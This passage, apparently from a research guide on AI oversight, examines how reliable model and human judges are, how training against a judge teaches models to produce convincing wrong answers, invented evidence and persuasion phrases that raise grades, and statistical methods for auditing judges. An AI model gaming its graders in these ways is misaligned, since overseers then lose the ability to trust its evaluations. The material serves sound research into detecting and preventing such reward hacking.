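The equivalent number measures how much the votes narrow the uncertainty in an average, and it doesn't imply that an overseer could replace eleven judges with four. But the overseer can't multiply the odds once for every approval, as the first section did for independent judges.

A high correlation between errors can also come from the way researchers calculate it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters guess independently and at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The 0.77 is therefore poor evidence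 that the models share misconceptions, though they may.

Shared mistakes do more damage on some tasks than on others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, so the right answer was often present and outvoted. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but an overseer without an answer key couldn't have known which model that was, so the vote may still have been a sensible choice.

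*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports much better results from agreement between models. Several models chose among 12 candidate answers written by one strong model. On one benchmark, their choices were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's most common answer. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors.

The form of the questions may explain much of the contrast. A multiple-choice question gives every model the same few wrong options, and one of them is often tempting. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer has countless wrong answers, so models that fail in different ways will rarely reach the same number. Agreement between models is then much stronger evidence that their answer is correct, unless the problem leads them all to the same mistake. Before relying on agreement, an overseer can test the models on questions with known answers,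 in the same format as the real task, and count how often models that are wrong give the same wrong answer.

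## When training teaches a model to convince the judge

An overseer who has measured a judge's error rates can't assume they will hold once a model trains on that judge's verdicts, because training changes the answers the judge sees.

Suppose a model's wrong answers are either careless or well presented, and the judge approves 20% of the careless ones and 80% of the well-presented ones. If three-quarters are careless, the judge's false positive rate is 35%. Training reinforces whatever the judge approves, so well-presented wrong answers become more common. Once they make up three-quarters of the wrong answers, the false positive rate is 65%, even though the judge approves each kind at the same rate as before.

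Training on verdicts can still make a model more accurate. But on questions where the model never finds the right answer, it can raise its reward only by getting more of its wrong answers approved. In an extreme case, a model trained on consensus rewards collapsed to giving the same answer to every question.

### People judging a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long QuALITY passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark, where a program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's tests, which average 34 per problem.

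Human evaluators were too expensive to use during training, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well (0.59) as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

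People then judged answers to 250 questions per task. The answers came from the models before and after training, and the evaluators didn't know which was which. The 35 evaluators on the reading task had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 student programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval rate | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
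|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, but the false positive rate rose by as much as 24.1 points on reading and by 18.3 on programming. This rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, the model picked the same wrong option both times, so the rise must come from its arguments. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a drop in evaluators' effort doesn't explain the rise either.

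The evaluators' written comments describe how training changed the arguments. Before training, the model sometimes defended one option and ended up supporting the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, and its remaining fallacies were harder to spot. In one answer about academic publishing, it supplied quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

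After training, the programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the code often passed. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then ran a control that used the ground truth as the reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and on a subset of 160 questions the false positive rate rose much less than before. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the main result, which arose because the models had learned to exploit mistakes in the substitute rewards.

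Blinding the judge is riskier in training than in evaluation. A blinded judge will make some mistakes when it grades a fixed set of answers, but if it also supplies the reward, training teaches the model which mistakes the judge makes. An overseer who has answer keys for some training questions should use them to calculate the reward, even if there are good reasons to hide them from whoever evaluates the finished model.

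### What the reward model couldn't see

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran the reading task with the general reward model. They found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage. The model in training was given only the beginning, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. Under these conditions, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it can improve only its argument. In the rerun, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

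Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the original restrictions but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short and that programs had a length limit, which may have encouraged dense code.

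The original researchers told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, since people with little time can't check a long text either. But the paper hadn't mentioned this, and its own evaluators did have the passage. The criticism is convincing for ordinary practice, and it also applies to MisleadLM, the model from this project on which Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction.

The experiment can still help an overseer decide what to withhold. The reward models lacked both the source evidence and the answer key, and training against them produced arguments that misled people who had the evidence but little time. Restoring the evidence, along with the other changes, allowed training to improve accuracy without an answer key.

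*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related side effect of training on human feedback. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. On a set of marketplace tasks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This change in how the model talks is weaker evidence than a measured rise in false approvals.

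### The same effect with model judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 model-judge pairings. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it approved 80% of correct solutions at the start of training. The table shows five of the pairings. "Late" means steps 101 to 150, and accuracy is measured on 200 problems kept out of training.

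| Judge | Size of trained model | False positive rate, start → late | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 billion | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 billion | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5 billion | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |

In one solution that the 7B judge approved, the trained model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang used the true answers as the reward, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, an improvement it had missed when trained on the judge's reward. The smaller model made no clear gain even with the true answers, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is little evidence of that judge's quality.

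Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end, and larger judges within a model family were also fooled less. An overseer should therefore choose the best judge available, but even the best one here approved about half the wrong solutions late in training.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B judge its own answers to school math problems and trained it to prefer the ones it approved. To keep accuracy low, Zhou suppressed the model's usual reasoning. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control that rewarded true answers, approval didn't diverge from accuracy. The newly approved wrong answers were short­er and neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes, so a filter for padding or flattery would have missed them.

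Zhou also derives a limit on how far approval can exceed accuracy. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct,

$$\text{approval} - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \le 1-a$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can't exceed 80 points, and training brought it to 74. When the models could reason normally, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model mostly gets wrong.

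After the model was trained against its own verdicts, its wrong answers also fooled judges from other families more often. Zhou tried approving an answer only if judges from three families all approved it, but this rule still let through 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Using the rule as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges approved from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, was also fooled more often.

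Checking with a stronger judge afterwards may not reveal the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general requests. When the training judge gave a score without reasoning, the models earned more and more reward while a stronger judge's scores for them fell, so the failure was at least visible. When the training judge reasoned first, the models also scored well with the stronger judge, but largely because they had found a kind of misleading output that fooled both judges.

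The effect only partly carries over to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge approved its own model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had mostly memorised individual wrong answers that earned a reward, and a short factual answer leaves little room for persuasion. Habits of form, such as length, did carry over. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions.

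Doubts about a whole type of question also spread, and they cause the opposite error. One strict judge rejected 11 of a model's 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, when asked questions it had not trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, and named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked "I don't know". Neither its overall accuracy nor how often it abstained showed this loss.

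### Phrases that ask for a better mark

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested persuasion without any training. They took wrong solutions from six sets of mathematics problems and added a sentence irrelevant to the mathematics, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution, praise for the judge's expertise, or a mention of how hard the author had worked. Fourteen model judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, and all were susceptible to some extent.

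The largest average rise was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5-turbo read that the method matched reasoning it had approved before. GPT-4o was the most resistant, with rises of up to 4.2%. Appeals to pity often backfired. Larger models weren't much more resistant, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion only partly worked.

The scores without any added sentence are more worrying, because three of the judges gave these wrong solutions averages between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5. Some partial credit may be fair, but if an overseer treated 3 as a pass, these high scores would be a much bigger problem than the effect of flattery.

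Fixed phrases are also a weaker test of a judge than training is. Hwang and colleagues wrote their sentences in advance, and a program could find and delete similar ones. A model in training can try thousands of variations and keep whatever convinces its particular judge, including errors with no suspicious wording to delete.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

One remedy is to reward a model for being easy to check as well as correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this on school mathematics with known answers:

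1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful prover earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train it again from the start, and repeat.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. A model trained only for correct answers wrote solutions that became long and eventually almost unintelligible as training went on, and people judged them less accurately. After the game, the helpful prover was more accurate than the original model, and people could check its solutions about as well as the original's. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

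The game made the verifier harder to fool, which ordinary training on a fixed judge doesn't do. But the model trained in the game was only about 60% accurate, compared with about 80% for one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. A verifier as large as the prover also didn't become more robust, and one ten thousand times smaller made training unstable.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver trains only to be correct, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Together they were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. The rewritten solutions looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and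 Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

Both methods leave errors that the verifier can't detect. In Kim and Lee's game, the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the theory rewards it for making that answer as convincing as possible. Both also need known answers during training. An overseer could train on questions with known answers and hope that the explanations stay clear on questions without them, but neither experiment tested that.

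### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou got a much larger reduction in false approvals by changing the order of the judge's work. When the judge was told to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, it still approved 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it approved only 1.2%, even though it could see the model's solution throughout. A judge that solved the problem without seeing the model's solution did equally well, and approved 97% of correct answers. When this blind check was used as the training reward, it approved none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

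The conditions were very favourable, since the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, while the model it was grading, held back by the answer format, got 80% wrong. Under this method, the judge approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the model gets wrong, which may well be the harder ones. On programming problems, solving first helped judges with 8 billion parameters but made a judge with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. This fits the earlier finding that a judge's own answers are a poor standard for grading questions it can't answer.

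The judge also rejects correct answers that it fails to find itself. The method requires a final answer that a program can match, so it can't yet be used for essays or advice.

### Judging a stripped-down restatement

An overseer could also have another model reduce each answer to its claims and calculations, and show the judge only those. This should remove flattery and appeals to experts, and it might make a tangled argument easier to follow. None of these experiments tested this directly, and the ones on training suggest it would not be enough. A restatement of the picture problem would still contain the wrong total, and invented statistics would look much the same in a list of claims.

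A restatement can introduce its own errors. The model that writes it may quietly correct a faulty step, which makes a wrong answer look right, or drop a condition that a correct answer depends on. The overseer should keep the originals and check a sample of restatements against them. For claims about a document, the judge still needs the relevant passages.

### Comparing wrong answers before and after training

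To find out whether training has made a model more convincing, an overseer can repeat the comparison that Wen and colleagues made:

1. Set aside questions with known answers, and keep them out of training.
2. Save the model before training. Have the original and trained versions answer all the questions.
3. Keep the questions that both versions got wrong.
4. Have the judge grade both sets of wrong answers in random order, without saying which version wrote them. Use a fresh call for each answer. A human judge should see each question only once.
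5. Compare the two false positive rates.

The third step matters because when a model improves honestly, most of its remaining mistakes will be on hard questions. Suppose the judge approves 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones. Before training, the model gets 30 easy and 30 hard questions wrong, so the false positive rate is 40%. After training, it still gets 5 of those easy questions and 25 of the hard ones wrong. The rate rises to 53%, even though the wrong answers are no more convincing than before. If the overseer compares only the 30 questions that both versions got wrong, the rate is 53% for both.

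The test needs a fair number of shared mistakes. If the judge newly approves 35 of 100 shared mistakes and newly rejects 11, the rise of 24 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 shared mistakes, 7 new approvals and 2 new rejections give about the same rise, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

On tasks with many possible wrong answers, the overseer should also check whether the new mistakes are smaller, since a program with one bug deserves more credit than a program with ten. The share of tests a program passes is a rough measure of how wrong it is.

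The overseer should make the same comparison on the questions that both versions got right. If the judge now approves more of these answers too, it may have become easier to please in general, or the correct explanations may have become clearer. If the model can decline to answer, the overseer should also count, by topic, the questions the model used to answer correctly and now refuses. Yue and Vance's model would have passed a test that covered only wrong answers.

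Finally, the overseer should run the test with the judge whose verdicts they will act on, as well as with the one that supplied the reward. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming reward came from two simple tests, but human evaluators approved the faulty programs.

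## Auditing the blinded judge with a few known answers

An overseer can keep the judge blind and still measure its error rates, as long as someone else knows some of the answers. The cleanest way is to let the judge grade everything first, then draw a random sample of the graded answers and have experts label each one correct or wrong. The judge can't treat the sampled answers differently, because the overseer picks them only after the judge has graded them.

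If experts can't label new answers quickly enough, the overseer can start with questions whose answers are known. The model under evaluation should generate new answers to them, and the overseer should mix these with the others the judge reviews, in the same format. A human judge who spots the test items may take more care over them, and a model judge may have memorized a published benchmark. The overseer must keep the labels out of the judge's input and the questions out of training.

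### Correcting the approval rate

The labelled sample gives the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Together with the share of all answers that the judge approves, they determine the model's accuracy:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{approval rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

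If the invented judge from the first section, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40, approves 75% of a model's answers, the model's accuracy is (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 70%. This judge's approval rate overstates accuracy below 80% and understates it above 80%. A model that was right 95% of the time would get only 87.5% of its answers approved.

Suppose that training makes the model's wrong answers more convincing and the FPR rises to 0.65. Accuracy is still 70%, but approval rises to 82.5%. An overseer who keeps using the old rates will calculate an accuracy of 85%, so the correction doubles the false improvement from 7.5 points to 15. With the new rates, the formula gives 70% again.

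Sometimes the approval rate alone is enough to show that the TPR and FPR are out of date. If they were still correct, the approval rate could not stay above the TPR or below the FPR, so an approval rate of 92% would imply an impossible accuracy of 104%. But an approval rate of 82.5% is within the possible range, so only new labels would show that the TPR and FPR were out of date.

The correction still works when the labelled sample and the test set differ only in their share of correct answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share in the labelled sample, left the test set unchanged, and found that the correction still worked. This helps when mistakes are rare. If a model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers will contain about ten wrong ones, which is too few to measure the FPR. The overseer can add more wrong answers, as long as they are genuine mistakes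 by the same model and were chosen without using the judge's verdicts.

The rates at which a judge approves correct and incorrect answers, measured on one model, may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, approved Gemma's answers 12.7 points less often than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. The two rates differed by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's.

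Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between the rates for each model and weakening the conclusion if either gap is small or the two gaps differ. Passing this check isn't enough. On mathematics questions, the gaps showed no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points when the models were nearly tied.

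### How precise a 200-answer audit is

The correction has a sampling error, which Lee and colleagues calculate from this variance:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-A)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \frac{A^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $J$ is TPR − FPR, $p$ is the approval rate, $A$ is the corrected accuracy, and $n$ is the number of answers the judge has graded. The labelled sample contains $m_0$ wrong answers and $m_1$ correct ones.

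Suppose the invented judge grades 10,000 answers and experts label 200 of them, 60 as wrong and 140 as correct. The standard error is 5.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%. Having the judge grade more answers would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

The overseer could get a better estimate by ignoring the judge. The experts found that 140 of 200 randomly chosen answers were correct, which gives an estimate of 70% with a margin of error of only 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues show that for the correction to beat this simple count, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though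 GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' count and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky sample. Suppose the experts find that 68% of the labelled answers are correct, and the judge approved 72% of the labelled answers but 75% of all answers. The sample was probably a little worse than the whole, so the estimate should go up. The improved version of the method multiplies the 3-point difference by a weight that depends on how informative the judge is. For this judge the weight is about 0.56, so the estimate becomes 69.7%.

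The table gives the 95% margins for the same 200 labels, before and after the FPR rises. In both columns, the correction uses freshly measured rates.

| Method | FPR of 0.40 | FPR of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ±10.3 points | ±20.3 points |
| Experts' labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Labels adjusted with the judge's verdicts | ±5.4 points | ±6.1 points |

The adjusted count is the best way to measure accuracy on the batch the sample came from. The error-rate correction is for later batches that have no labels of their own, and it works there only while the judge's error rates stay the same.

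The overseer also needs the labels to detect a change in those rates. If the FPR has risen from 0.40 to 0.65 between two audits, an overseer with 60 wrong answers in each audit has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 20 in each, the chance is less than 40%.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on how many ground-truth labels a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth, an unbiased method that combines the verdicts with n labels can be at most as precise as one that uses n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone. For the invented judge, ρ² is 0.28, so 200 labels combined with its verdicts can give at most the precision of 278 labels.

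If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so such a judge can't cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many answers it grades.

For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are false alarms, but the overseer needs labels to find that out. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge. If the judge instead made its 100 mistakes by approving every answer, it would save no labels.

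The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the overseer samples at random from the whole stream. It covers unbiased methods that treat the judge as a black box and don't model which questions it is likely to get wrong. For prediction-powered inference, the limit also holds when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four.

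Experiments tested the limit on MMLU, with three models as judges, and on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge. The best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. Letting a judge give probabilities increased the savings and pushed one more case slightly above two.

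Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. On all but a few problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. The theorem's main assumption fails in such cases, but the saving can still be small. The invented judge is right 81% of the time about a model that is right 70% of the time, yet it makes each label worth only 1.4 labels without a judge.

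### Working with limits on the judge's errors

Sometimes the overseer has no labels for the current answers but knows roughly how often the judge errs. Suppose past audits suggest a TPR between 0.85 and 0.95 and an FPR between 0.30 and 0.50. If the judge approves 75% of the answers, the correction formula puts accuracy between 56% and 82%. That range may be enough to reject a model that has to be 90% accurate, but not to choose between two models with similar accuracy.

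*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such limits on the judge's error rates with a small labelled sample. Within those limits, the method finds the accuracy and the two error rates that best fit all the verdicts and labels together. The limits could come from elsewhere, but in the paper's experiments they come from the labelled sample, so the method reduces the need for labels without removing it.

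In tests on classifying toxic comments and detecting unsafe replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

The limits make the estimate more stable but don't guarantee that it is accurate. Each is a 75% interval, so there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two misses the true rate. Wrong limits bias the estimate, even with more verdicts. The researchers also show that, for fixed error rates, if only 10% of answers are wrong, an error in the assumed TPR shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed FPR.

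### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Each option belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer (a full label), while a "no" only rules out one option (a complementary label).

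If a question has $K$ options and the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share $q$ of the complementary labels, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

A model that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly gets 30% wrong. One of the three wrong options is ruled out at random, so the model picks it in a third of its errors, or on 10% of all questions. The model therefore avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, and the formula gives 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70, or 70%.

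Each complementary label carries less information than a full one. In this example, it would take about 770 complementary labels to match the precision of 200 full ones. With 16 options and a model that is right 22% of the time, as on one of the financial tests, it would take about 65 complementary labels to match each full one.

Yin and colleagues also combined the two kinds of label. On four of five exam tests, the combined estimate was within one point of the accuracy on the full dataset. On GPQA, a small set of difficult science questions, it was almost 6 points too high.

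The researchers generated all the complementary labels from known answers, so these specialists never made mistakes, but real specialists would make some. If a specialist ruled out their own option in one of every ten cases where it was correct, the formula would give about 64% in the four-option example instead of 70%. An overseer should therefore include some questions with known answers to test the specialists too.

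### Accepting an answer after bounded checks

An overseer may need to decide about a single answer, which an average accuracy can't settle. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a procedure that limits the chance of accepting a false claim without any labelled answers. Suppose a model claims that its conference schedule has no conflicts:

1. The reviewer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one.
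2. The reviewer draws a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant records.
3. The reviewer checks the records against the originals, and rejects the claim if the check fails.
4. Each passed check increases an evidence score, which starts at 1. The reviewer divides the score by the highest probability that a false claim would pass that check.
5. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of approving a false claim. If the reviewer runs out of time first, the claim fails.

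If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most $q$, and the reviewer performs the check correctly with probability at least $c$, the divisor is 1 − $c$(1 − $q$). The main theorem then bounds the chance of ever accepting a false claim by δ, no matter how the model responds.

The guarantee can require many checks. With 100 requirements, a reviewer who is 90% reliable and a δ of 5%, a claim must pass 332 checks. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200, and would miss a single conflict just 1% of the time if the reviewer's mistakes were independent. A true claim also has to pass all 332 checks, and with a reviewer this unreliable, the minimum chance of passing that the procedure guarantees is practically zero.

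Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose a false claim. For a product of two large matrices, a quick randomised test catches a wrong result at least half the time, so a wrong result passes five correctly performed tests at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, allowing for human error, five tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time. Their figures for human reliability are assumptions that no experiment has tested.

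The procedure suits schedules, calculations and other claims with a complete list of things to check. An overseer can't use it for an essay or a diagnosis unless someone can show how likely a false claim is to fail each check.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Labelled questions tend to be easier than the ones an overseer most needs help with, and a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the two. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers, without the formal checks. On GPQA, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

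An overseer who corrected the second set of verdicts with the rates from the first would calculate an accuracy of 31%, when it was actually 19%. But this failure doesn't always happen. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 on the harder exam, it accepted 73% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

*RubricEval* (2026), which tests whether judges apply individual criteria correctly, found a similar drop. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy cases and 56.0% on the hard ones. The drop for the open model gpt-oss-120b was only about half as large, so an overseer can't assume that every judge's accuracy falls by the same amount on hard cases.

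*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that judges recognised fewer correct answers as problems got harder, but that their ability to catch wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty. Wrong answers were harder to catch when a stronger model produced them. An audit based on an older model's mistakes is therefore likely to underestimate the FPR, even if the questions are as hard as the real ones.

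Some evidence suggests that audit results transfer to other questions. *UQ* (2025), a project on judging answers to unsolved questions, tested its judges on Humanity's Last Exam and then on a separate development set for the unsolved questions. The pattern of accuracy was much the same on both. But measuring accuracy requires answers that someone can check, so the result can't show how the judges do on questions that nobody can answer.

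The difference in a judge's accuracy between two tasks is also a poor guide to whether a correction will carry over from one to the other. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, examined 1,176 transfers between subjects, using 13 judges. They adjusted each judge's scores to match the true probabilities in one subject, then applied the adjustment to another. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the failure of the adjustment was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. On answers from another model, the correlation was 0.09.

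The safest approach is to spend some of the labelling budget on the hardest questions that experts can still answer, even if each takes days. About 30 wrong answers would be enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 40% from one of 80%. The overseer should report the rates separately by difficulty. If the judge gets steadily worse as questions get harder, the average will understate its error rate on questions that experts can't answer.

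### Refreshing the sample

The overseer should draw a new labelled sample whenever the model, the judge, the judge's instructions or the kind of question changes. During training, this means auditing each version of the model that might be released.

It also helps to keep a fixed set of labeled old answers and have the judge regrade them at each audit. If the error rates on them change, the judge has changed, perhaps because its developer updated it. If they stay the same while the error rates on new answers rise, the new answers are harder to judge.

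Combining new labels with old ones can hide a sudden change. Suppose the overseer labels 50 answers a month, of which 15 are wrong, and calculates the judge's rates from the last four months of labels. If the FPR jumps from 0.40 to 0.65 this month, the four-month figure rises only to about 0.46. The overseer should compare the newest labels with the older ones before combining them, and label more answers straight away if the new rate looks higher.
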